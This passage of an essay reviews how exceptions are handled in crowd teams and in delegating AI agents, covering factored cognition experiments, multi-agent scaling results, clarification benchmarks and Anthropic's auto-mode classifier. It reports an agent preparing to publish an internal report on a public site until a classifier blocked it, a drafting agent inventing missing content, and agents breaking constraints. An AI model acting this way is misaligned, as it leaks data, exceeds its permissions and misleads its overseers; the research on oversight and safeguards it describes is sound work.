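There is better evidence that some kinds of help improve the work than that a manager's approval does. Turkomatic's workers did much better when someone who knew the purpose of the job could correct them. The workflow teams needed a way to act on better ideas. A requester could meet both needs by explaining the purpose to all the workers and letting them change the plan, although this would not settle a quarrel like the one between the director and the illustrator.

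### What researchers have tried since

Most algorithms for forming crowd teams give workers little say in whom they work with, but some later work gives them more. *Exploring self organisation in crowd teams* builds on an alternative called team dating, in which people try out several possible teammates and rate them. An algorithm uses the ratings to place people with partners they chose. In a creative task, this helped form efficient teams. People who have chosen each other may find it easier to sort out a problem together, but choosing a partner doesn't settle who decides when the two disagree.

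*Self-Reflective Crowds* explores another way to help workers without adding a manager. Requesters find it hard to guide a large crowd through creative work, so the paper examines whether workers can produce guidance for those who come after them. This could help with recurring exceptions. If an early worker finds that half the photographs are too blurred to describe, she could leave a note on how to handle them. Such notes would be less useful for new problems, and a wrong note might mislead everyone who read it.

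Crowd workers also help one another without any system designed for it. Many use online forums to complain, confide in each other and get around a platform's shortcomings. The requester neither set up nor pays for this lateral relation, and may not know about it. Like the private repairs in flash organizations, it can keep the work going without fixing the requester's bad instructions.

Valentine and Bernstein have continued to develop flash teams. *Flash Teams as the Future of Work*, an article they wrote with others on Upwork's website, lists confusing hierarchies and unclear decision-making authority among the common problems of ordinary teams. Upwork makes its money from freelance hiring, so it has an interest in the idea. Valentine and Bernstein's book on flash teams describes teams that can change course quickly when something unexpected happens, and that use AI to help recruit people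 and manage the team. In 2014, Foundry already did a little of a manager's work by rescheduling late tasks without anyone's approval, but a person still made the harder decisions, such as whether to replace the illustrator.

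## Who handles exceptions when AI agents delegate to other AI agents?

AI agents can divide a job much as Turkomatic's crowd workers did. A delegating agent gives subtasks to subagents, often copies of the same model, and combines their answers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes subagents that carry out a narrow specification from those that may set their own subgoals and delegate in turn.

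A subagent typically starts with only the instructions and files it receives. This keeps its work short, but if the delegating agent leaves something out, the subagent and any agents below it won't have that information.

### Questions split into smaller questions

In 2018, the nonprofit research organization Ought worked on a version of recursive delegation, which it called factored cognition, with people in place of AI agents. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Because the tasks are only mostly independent, exceptions can still arise.

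Each participant sees one question in her own workspace and can't see the other workspaces. She can answer the question, take notes or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person, who has the same choices, and a budget limits the size of the tree of questions. Ought planned to record these short steps and train AI systems to imitate them. People could then inspect the reasoning one step at a time, and a large enough tree might answer questions that no participant could answer alone.

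Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019, which three participants can do together without knowing what the result is for. One works out 300 × 5,019, another works out 50 × 5,019, and the third adds the two results to the remaining 5,019 to get 1,761,669.

A question about the size of a football field is less self-contained, because the person answering may not know which sport or which unit the asker has in mind. An American football field covers 4,351 square metres and a soccer field 7,140. The taxonomy suggests two possible additions to the design, letting her send a question back or letting her look at the questions above hers in the tree to see what the answer is for. In the basic design, she could only answer an unclear question as well as she could or split it.

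### When a question lacked its context

Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people split up questions, mostly from reading comprehension tests. Participants sometimes received a subquestion and a time budget that they couldn't put to good use, and had to choose between using the time anyway and returning it. They proposed norms for this choice but had not yet agreed on any that everyone followed.

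In another experiment that year, people worked on programming puzzles in relay. Each player had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to the next. They made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. One player, commenting on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. The players' programming skills varied widely, so missing context can't explain all the failures.

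People also misread questions that were clear enough. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a response in which several people get the same subtask and vote on the answer. Voting can correct one person's mistake, but a later experiment showed why it may not help when everyone lacks the same fact.

Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert who had read the whole text built a small tree of evidence for each claim, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the tree, and at least four judges assessed each step. In the main analysis of errors, a step passed only if about three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than not. The analysis covered 49 trees, 25 of them for false claims.

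The judges accepted nine of the false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judges saw quotations from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fitted the claim, but they didn't see the part that mentioned one of them was a college graduate. They also rejected 12 of the 24 true claims, in three cases partly because the claim was ambiguous or poorly defined.

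Ought identified these causes by going through the trees afterwards, and most of the nine trees had more than one fault. Ought also had no comparison group of judges who read the whole review. Still, the film example shows how several careful people can all fail to notice missing context. No judge had a reason to report an exception, because nothing in the step looked wrong.

### Two correct prices and a wrong comparison

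The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose a company wants the cheaper of two three-year software contracts, with technical support included. A delegating agent assigns each contract to a different subagent and tells both to report the three-year price. Contract A costs 120,000 plus 24,000 for support, and Contract B costs 130,000 with support included.

Both subagents follow their instructions without error, and they report 120,000 for contract A and 130,000 for contract B. A is cheaper by 10,000 on those figures, but only B's price includes support. With support, A costs 144,000, which makes B cheaper by 14,000. A more capable model reading only contract A would still not know what contract B includes. Only an agent that sees both contracts can tell that the prices are not comparable. The subagents are in the same position as Galbraith's dispatcher, who needed a fact from the next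 department.

A better instruction would have prevented the problem, but somebody would have had to think of support beforehand. Even then, the delegating agent might have missed a setup fee or a price rise in the third year.

Even rare exceptions are likely to appear somewhere in a large tree of delegated tasks. If a job has 50 independent subtasks and each has a 2% chance of producing an exception, the chance of at least one exception is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 200 subtasks, it is about 98%.

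Subtasks are not really independent if one agent writes the instructions for all of them. At the extreme, a flawed instruction might affect either all 50 or none. There would then be a 2% chance of 50 exceptions arriving together and a 98% chance of none. The average is still one exception per job, as it is with independent subtasks, but a handler who can deal with only one at a time would find this case much harder.

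### Five ways to deal with the exception

Suppose the subagent reading contract A notices the support clause and that its instructions don't mention support. Designers can handle this in at least five ways.

| Design | Mechanism | Likely result for the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Guess** | The subagent picks the likeliest meaning and carries on | It reports either 120,000 or 144,000 |
| **Retry or vote** | Several copies do the subtask, and a program takes the most common answer | Most copies make the same guess |
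| **Split further** | The subagent divides its subtask and delegates the parts | It gets separate prices for software and support, but still doesn't know which to report |
| **Ask a peer** | The two subagents compare what they have found | They discover that only B's price includes support |
| **Return** | The delegating agent takes the subtask back and changes the plan | It asks for both prices with support and chooses B |

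Guessing takes almost no time or effort, so it is reasonable when a mistake would be easy to reverse. But the delegating agent may receive a bare number and be unable to tell a guess from a fact. A subagent can reduce this danger by reporting its assumption, for instance "120,000, support not included". Tomašev and colleagues worry about longer chains, in which one agent after another may carry out a slightly misunderstood request without questioning it.

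Ought's taxonomy describes a way to make early answers easier to correct. Every question starts with the answer "I don't know", and later participants improve it. When an answer changes, the system marks the question above it as out of date so that somebody revises its answer too. A subagent that learned about support late could then still correct the comparison.

Voting among copies of an agent works when their errors are independent. If each copy is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is then right about 90% of the time. Suppose instead that half of each copy's errors come from an instruction that misleads every copy. Each copy is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is right only about 87% of the time. Adding copies can never raise this above 90%, because the instruction makes them all wrong in the other 10% of cases.

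Splitting helps when a subtask is too big, and it can make the result easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should delegate a subtask only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If verification would be too subjective or take too many resources, the agent keeps splitting until each piece suits an available check, such as an automated software test. But the two contract prices would pass such a check, because each matches the figure in its document. The error is in comparing them, which neither subtask includes. Splitting can also go on for too long. Ought described an extreme case in which 22 people had worked on 42 subquestions for over two months without reaching an answer.

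The subagents could discover the difference between the contracts by messaging each other, without involving the delegating agent. But they would have to know about each other, and each would need a reason to ask. Fifty subagents form 1,225 pairs, so they can't all check everything with each other. They would also need to know what the company wants, because A would still be the cheaper choice if the company had its own engineers and didn't need support.

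When a subtask returns to the delegating agent, that agent can use its knowledge of both contracts and of the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues set out a cycle for this kind of re-planning:

1. The delegating agent watches for triggers. Some come from outside, such as a changed specification, a failed online service or a more urgent task. Others come from a subagent that runs slowly, exceeds its budget, fails a check or stops responding.
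2. It looks for the cause and decides how quickly it has to act.
3. It adjusts a setting, gives the subtask to another subagent or redoes the division of the whole job.
4. If necessary, it refers the problem up the chain to the agent that first delegated the job, or to a person.

How the system should respond to a failure depends mainly on whether the damage is reversible. If a draft email fails a check, the system can automatically reassign it to another subagent. If the failure involves an important and irreversible action, such as deleting a database, the system must stop or refer the matter to a person.

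The triggers from inside the job could all miss the problem with the contracts, because both subagents answer on time, within budget and in the right format. The delegating agent learns of the problem only if a subagent mentions support or if someone has written a check that the prices cover the same things. The cycle is also a proposal, so it isn't evidence of how often re-planning would succeed.

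A subagent may have to return a subtask even when it knows what to do. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, so that one compromised subagent can't do much harm. The subagent reading contract A might therefore have no access to contract B, and so lack the authority to look up the missing fact, like the clinic receptionist who needed permission to waive a fee.

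Returning everything to one agent can create the bottleneck that Galbraith described, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They propose a market instead, in which agents bid for new subtasks at auction and an agent that defaults may have to pay the extra cost of replacing it. An agreement can also name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first misses a deadline. No manager has to make a decision then, but the backup would receive the same incomplete instruction. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that barely qualified agents could pass a task back and forth, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this.

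### Central, peer and independent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared several of these arrangements experimentally in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools.

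A single agent served as the baseline. In the independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the peer teams, agents debated over several rounds. In the central teams, one agent divided the work, checked the results and combined them. Hybrid teams combined central control with some messages between peers. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

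| Task | Single agent | Independent | Peer | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| **Web research** | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| **Software repair** | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| **Making items in Minecraft** | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Teams helped most with financial analysis, which divides naturally. One subagent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, while a single agent had to study these one after another. The Minecraft tasks were sequential. To make a wall from a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed to be a separate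 job. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

The central teams did better than the independent ones on all five tasks in the table, so it seems useful to have someone compare the results. But the peer teams, which had no one above them, beat the central ones on three of the five. On the sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands to a computer, independent teams succeeded 35.0% of the time and central teams 27.8%. Kim and colleagues used 20 examples of each software and command-line task, so the smaller differences there could easily be due to chance.

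Extra computation, rather than exception handling, may explain most of the gains in financial analysis. Teams with a central agent gained about 28 percentage points over a single agent, while independent teams gained about 20 points without communicating, so roughly 70% of the central teams' gain didn't require a handler. The other 8 points may have come from the central agent catching mistakes and filling gaps.

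It may also have achieved them by using more computation. Kim and colleagues report that they gave every arrangement the same budget of reasoning tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. But they report 67.7 successes per fixed number of tokens for single agents and 21.5 for central teams. The average success rates were almost identical, at 46.6% and 46.3%, which implies that the central teams used about three times as many tokens. The shared budget may not have included all the messages between agents. If it didn't, the comparison can't separate the effect of better handling from that of more computation.

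The data on particular errors are closer to the contract example. Kim and colleagues counted context omissions, in which an agent fails to use a fact that someone has already established. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for peer teams and 8.3% for central teams. Kim and colleagues report a 66.8% reduction for central teams, measured from the top of the single-agent range. Measured from the bottom, the reduction is about 47%. Either way, both peers and a central agent appear to restore missing context. These figures don't cover how often a subagent returned a faulty subtask or what the central agent did with it.

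In the same experiment, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and central teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not how many more mistakes the teams made. Independent teams failed at about 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all the results, the amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

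The study's best-supported finding was that a team adds less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Newer models can do much more alone than the nine tested, so a team may no longer help with some of the same tasks.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the best model should be the manager. On web research, teams with strong subagents and a weak central agent did better than teams with the reverse, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, they also did better than all-strong teams, by 42% to 32%. In Garicano's repair shop, by contrast, the manager knows the most. If subagents must find the facts themselves, a strong central agent may be unable to make up for what they missed. But the test was small and covered only one set of tasks.

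*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues, identifies 14 ways that teams of agents fail, according to a summary by Kim and colleagues. They are faults in the specification, misunderstandings between agents, or failures to verify the work. The contract example begins with a fault in the specification, but a check on the comparison could still catch it.

### A checker that sees different documents

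In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) cites Galbraith and uses organization theory to design a group of AI agents that write documents. An agent called the Composer drafts the text. The Corroborator, which can read all the sources, checks whether they support the draft. The Critic can't open the sources and judges whether the argument makes sense to someone who has only the draft and the assignment.

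Waites ran 474 small tasks, and the system completed 69% of them. The Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Completed tasks averaged 4.3 rounds of drafting and review, and quality scores rose 79% between the first and last versions. Each completed task cost an average of $0.29.

One task was impossible to do honestly because it called for a review of research literature and the agents had only raw records of searches. The Composer at first tried to invent the missing content. After repeated objections over five rounds, the system refused the task and proposed alternatives, though nobody had instructed it to do so. This returned the exception to the person who had set the task.

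All the agents used models from the same family, so the Corroborator didn't need to be a more capable model than the Composer. The Corroborator's job was to compare the draft with the sources. This fits the view that a handler can be useful because of what it looks at, even if it is no more skilled.

The evidence is limited, though. Waites did not test one agent reviewing its own work for the same number of rounds, and such an agent might also have refused in the end. The extra rounds required extra computation. The 52% figure is the Corroborator's own count, and the refusal is a single case. The system also drafted the paper, under Waites's direction.

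### Copies as workers and as handlers

In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) examined how far crowdsourcing methods carry over to AI. They reviewed 107 papers, 68 on crowd workflows and 39 on chains of calls to a language model. They then rebuilt three crowd workflows with AI in place of the workers, one for sorting items into categories, one for shortening text and one for writing short stories.

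Some of the methods worked well. Readers preferred the chain's stories to those from a single request, and users could control the plot more precisely. But the chain needed more explicit help than a crowd to produce varied ideas, because repeated calls to one model vary mainly through chance and lack the different experiences that strangers bring to a story. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that designers have to allow for a model's limited ability to check its own output.

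A delegating agent may misunderstand an instruction in the same way as a copy of itself, which limits upward referral as well as voting. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that if everyone in a market of agents delegates to the same few models, failures are more likely to happen together.

Using different models, which seems an obvious solution, has had mixed results so far. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. The centralized teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams that used only the stronger model. The mixed peer teams did 2 points better, and most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger model.

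Copying clearly helps when a handler is overloaded. If the manager in the overload example were an AI agent, a program could start 20 copies, each to decide one of the day's 20 exceptions. This would clear the queue, but the copies might contradict each other. If 20 subagents each asked whether to include support in a contract price, and half the copies said yes and half said no, the delegating agent would again be comparing unlike prices. Copies can therefore work in parallel only on exceptions that are unrelated, because related ones need a common decision.

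An AI handler can also return to an earlier point in its work. Ought noted that nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume from it later. Much of an AI agent's working state is text, which a program can store and restore. A subagent with a question could therefore consult the agent that wrote its instructions long after that agent had finished. The developers in the Stanford website teams couldn't always consult the designer, who might have left.

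### Galbraith's remedies for AI agents

All four of Galbraith's remedies have counterparts in groups of AI agents. Slack is spare tokens, time or money, which let a subagent retry a failed subtask without asking for more. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to exceed their budgets often, because resource use is hard to estimate in complex environments. A larger budget would reduce the number of overruns that subagents refer upward, but it wouldn't help with the contracts, because rereading contract A gives a subagent no information about contract B.

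A self-contained unit, in which one agent reads both contracts, would solve that problem and would probably be the simplest arrangement for two short documents. The Minecraft results show how much a team can lose by dividing a job that one agent could finish. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents do short, low-risk and predictable tasks themselves, because the overhead of delegating them may exceed their value. With 500 contracts, one agent might run out of room to read them all and would have to divide the work.

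Messages between peers are a lateral relation, and the work they require grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues counted turns, each consisting of some reasoning and a response. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns, central teams 27.7 and peer teams 26.1. They fitted a curve to their results and predicted 69 turns for a team of six agents and 157 for a team of ten, which is more than twice as many turns for two-thirds more agents.

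Shared memory and automatic progress reports correspond to a vertical information system. A subagent could write each price and what it includes to a shared file, and the delegating agent could compare the entries before choosing. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues describe a more condensed version, in which each agent summarizes its subagent's work and passes the summary up. Their example summary gives the subtask's name, a quality score and the computing time used. This leaves the agent at the top much less to read, but it has the same weakness as the foreman's code for "material fault", because a high score for contract A would not show that support is missing.

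## Do AI agents report exceptions, and can people deal with those that reach them?

In the contract example, the delegating agent relied on a subagent to notice that the instructions left out technical support. Researchers have tested whether AI agents notice such gaps, mostly by counting how often an agent asks a question before it goes ahead.

### Instructions with a piece missing

Most of these tests start with a complete instruction and remove part of it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) deletes words such as "black" or "leather" from shopping requests, leaving only the type of product and a price limit. Because researchers know what they removed, they can tell when an agent should ask.

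Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, did this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. They wrote six incomplete versions of each task, in which information about the goal, the context (for instance, which file to use) or the constraints (for instance, which data are off limits) was either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). Each model attempted every version, including the complete one, three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

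Agents that asked a question got no answer, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result when it had the complete instruction.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
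| **Goal ambiguous** | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| **Goal missing** | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| **Context ambiguous** | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| **Context missing** | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| **Constraint ambiguous** | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| **Constraint missing** | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last two columns roughly indicate how often agents asked questions. If asking raised the chance of success from zero to the usual 76.5%, a gain of 24.1 points means that agents asked in about 32% of the runs with a missing goal. The same calculation gives about 4% for runs with a missing constraint.

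An agent that isn't given a goal can hardly continue, so it has a reason to stop. An agent that isn't given a constraint can finish the job without seeing anything wrong, much as Galbraith's dispatcher saw nothing wrong. It seems harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. But when the constraint was given but ambiguous, the agents could have noticed the ambiguity, and they still broke the constraint in 53% of runs.

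How often agents asked depended largely on the harness. With one called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses running the same models. A designer may therefore be able to get agents to report more exceptions without changing the model.

### Missed questions and needless ones

An agent that never asks can still score well if few cases require a question. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests coding agents that take over someone else's project. The agent should go ahead in 312 of the test's 349 cases and ask in the other 37. An agent that always went ahead would be right 89.4% of the time but would miss every exception that needed an answer.

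An agent can also ask too many questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' accounts of failed delegation into types, which include too little referral and too much. Researchers therefore measure both recall, the share of the necessary questions that an agent asks, and precision, the share of its questions that are necessary.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports both for programming tasks. It compares several ways of getting a model to ask questions, including its own method, which looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. Based on these figures, the last column gives a rough count of needless questions for every 100 the agent ought to ask.

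| Model and method | Precision | Recall | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5, direct prompting** | 59% | 15% | 10 |
| **GPT-5.5, CONTRA** | 50% | 37% | 36 |
| **GPT-5-mini, ClarifyGPT** | 14% | 37% | 238 |
| **GPT-5-mini, CONTRA** | 36% | 35% | 61 |

With direct prompting, GPT-5.5 rarely asked unnecessary questions, but it failed to ask 85 of every 100 necessary ones. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, asked more of the necessary questions with the smaller model, but it also interrupted people unnecessarily 238 times. Even the best of these results left more than 60 necessary questions unasked.

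Newer models ask questions sparingly too. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 website tasks, such as comparing products or ordering food. Another AI played the user. It rewrote each instruction in the words of one of 44 invented people, who might leave out a requirement, and answered up to five questions per task. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%.

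The nine models asked 609 questions in total, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the lost performance, presumably because it also had to be the right question. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user wanted and still got a requirement wrong, so unasked questions were not the main problem.

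Another 11% of these losses occurred because the agent stopped, as the user had told it to, and the scoring program counted this as failure. One user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped and waited. The program gave it no credit, but the user rated it five out of five. Training agents to do well on such a score would teach them not to refer decisions to users.

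Models also differ in how readily they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three older models 100 incomplete office tasks each and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through, by which time much of the work could rest on a guess. The tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), whose own set-up warns the agent that critical information may be missing, a warning few agents get in ordinary use.

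### Knowing whom to ask

In all these tests, an agent with a question has one obvious person to ask. In a company, it would also have to work out who knows the answer and who has the authority to decide. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in human resources who has to determine employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant and a benefits administrator. Some of the facts conflict, and some are confidential.

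One paper draws on Galbraith and other organization theorists to list six conditions that make work in an organization hard: dependence on other tasks, dispersed information, divided authority, timing, conflicting interests, and changes while the work is under way. Of the 522 prominent AI benchmarks it examined for these conditions, only 118, or 23%, were presented as including any of them, and 60 of those just one.

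Authority appeared in 27 benchmarks. In 11, it was a written policy for the agent to follow. Five required the agent to get confirmation from the person it was serving, and five left a decision to a named role, such as a manager. Almost none had the overlapping or shifting authority found in real companies, where a purchase might need a manager's approval only because its price has just crossed a limit. Of the 66 benchmarks with dispersed or conflicting information, only four had colleagues who held any of it.

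Claude Opus 5.5 classified the benchmarks from the papers that describe them, so it would have missed features that the papers leave out. Coverage is improving, with a third of the benchmarks published in 2026 including at least one of the conditions, compared with one of the 49 published before 2023. But an agent can still score well on most prominent benchmarks without having to find the right handler.

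### Procedures without their exceptions

Companies often give an AI agent their written procedures and expect it to work as their staff do. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that this doesn't work, partly because staff also know where the procedures fail. Staff learn this from cases that go wrong and seldom write it down.

One of their examples is a rule for customer service: when a customer is upset, show sympathy before discussing a solution. Suppose a customer wanted to know the exact amount of her refund, and repeated sympathy made her angrier. Staff who remember her will give the next such customer the figure. An agent that has only the rule will keep sympathizing. Li and Zhao identify four things that it lacks:

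1. **The limits of the rule.** Nothing in the procedure mentions customers for whom sympathy backfires.
2. **The facts of the present case.** Even an agent that knows some customers want comfort and others want a figure may not know which kind this one is.
3. **Who should find out.** An instruction to send "complex cases" to a person doesn't define complexity or tell that person what to decide.
4. **A way to learn.** After a mistake, the company may add another prohibition without recording what the agent should have checked.

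Their remedy is to compare a case where the rule worked with a similar one where it failed, and to find the smallest difference that explains the result. Here, the difference is what the customer needs. The company can therefore replace "send complex cases to a human" with "refer the case when you can't tell what the customer needs". The agent tries to find this out before it acts, by checking the customer's record or asking her. If neither works, it refers the case, and the person who receives it knows exactly what to judge.

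This is more useful advice than telling an agent to use its judgement, but Li and Zhao argue for it from examples and earlier research and have not shown that it reduces errors. The method also depends on staff admitting what went wrong. They may keep quiet if a permanent record of failures could count against them, and managers never hear about some repairs, such as the nurses' workarounds. The method can also only add exceptions someone has already met.

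### Developers' rules for uncovered cases

Developers need a general rule for new exceptions. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to THE Journal's report that month, the draft ranks human control above finishing the task, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier, a separate AI check that examines each action by Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, before it happens. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and Claude then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions one at a time. The classifier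 never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

An incident inside Anthropic shows why the second attempt needs checking. Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive. No instruction covered the failure, so Claude prepared to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the action and referred the decision to the user.

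Microsoft's rule should leave more tasks unfinished than Anthropic's, including some that had an acceptable alternative. But Anthropic's rule relies on the classifier to recognize a bad alternative. Neither rule helps an agent that hasn't noticed the exception, such as the agents in Huang and colleagues' tests that broke a constraint they had never seen.

### Approving without reading

If agents do refer their exceptions, the person at the top of a tree of agents can be overloaded in the same way as Galbraith's manager. For example, she might oversee four agents that each ask for permission 50 times an hour. If she needs 30 seconds to read a request properly, an hour's requests take her 100 minutes, so her backlog would grow without limit. She could clear it quickly by approving requests without reading them.

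Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic, but most of those requests are probably for harmless, routine commands. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

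The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, the fall during a session is what we would expect from fatigue. It also resembles Galbraith's claim that an organization that adopts no remedy performs worse by default. Here the requests don't wait longer, but the decisions become nearly worthless.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. However, the classifier checks for danger, so the subagents in the contract example could not have used it to find out whether the company wanted support included in the price.

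People examine some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a job. A plan comes once and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, while a permission request may be the fiftieth that day and concern a command the user barely understands. Users may therefore give more attention to one question about the goal than to fifty questions about the steps.

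Experienced users of AI agents seem to move towards stepping in only for exceptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved each step, while experienced ones let Claude Code run and stepped in when something went wrong. Even experienced users left more than 90% of steps alone. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agents' actions in simple tasks but 67% in complex ones, so people watched less closely where mistakes were probably harder to spot. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

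A referral can also arrive too late for a person to do much. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of failure, in which someone recognizes the problem and tries to transfer the task to a person, but the transfer does not restore human control. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When a question was beyond the AI's abilities and a person took over, customers gave about the same ratings as when a person had handled the whole chat, though the chat took longer. The person was much less able to rescue the chat if the customer was already upset. Workers who stepped in before the software called them partly reversed customers' bad mood. In this setting, a system that referred only desperate cases to save staff time would have sent staff the cases they could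 help least.

### A threshold for referral

An overloaded handler needs to receive fewer requests without losing the important ones. One approach is to compare the cost of asking with the cost of being wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent that knows its own chance of being right should refer a decision when

*chance of being right < 1 − (cost of referring / cost of a mistake)*

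If a mistake costs $40 and a person's time to decide costs $10, an agent should act on its own only when it is more than 75% likely to be right (1 − 10/40). An agent that is 90% likely to be right should act, because its mistakes will cost $4 per decision on average, which is less than the $10 cost of asking. At 60% they would cost $16, so it should ask.

The cost of referring a case should include the delay it causes everyone else in the queue. If the handler is so busy that referring one more case costs $20 in total, the threshold falls to 50%, and the agent should settle more cases itself. A fixed threshold will refer too many cases on busy days or too few on quiet ones.

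DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each case came with a statistic showing how reliable a prediction would be. They estimated the reliability at which each model referred half its cases, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. A company that swapped one for the other to save money could greatly change its managers' workload without meaning to.

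The models also overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons between their estimates and the real figures. In the example above, an agent that estimates its chance of being right at 85%, when it is really 70%, will act and cost $12 per decision instead of $10.

Instructions and training both helped models choose between acting and referring. When a mistake counted as four times as bad as a referral, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65% of the time. That rose to 87% when the researchers told it how bad each was and let it reason for longer. After training on worked examples of the calculation, a small Qwen model chose correctly almost every time, even in a field it had not trained on. But it was taking its chance of success from a statistic it had been given. Without the statistic, its accuracy fell to about 84%, and a subagent reading a contract has no such number.

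Users can instead set the threshold according to who a mistake would harm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets several agents run at once without approving their actions, but goes back to checking their work when it affects other teams. This is close to Galbraith's rule that who should handle an exception depends on which units it affects.

### Authority that grows with a good record

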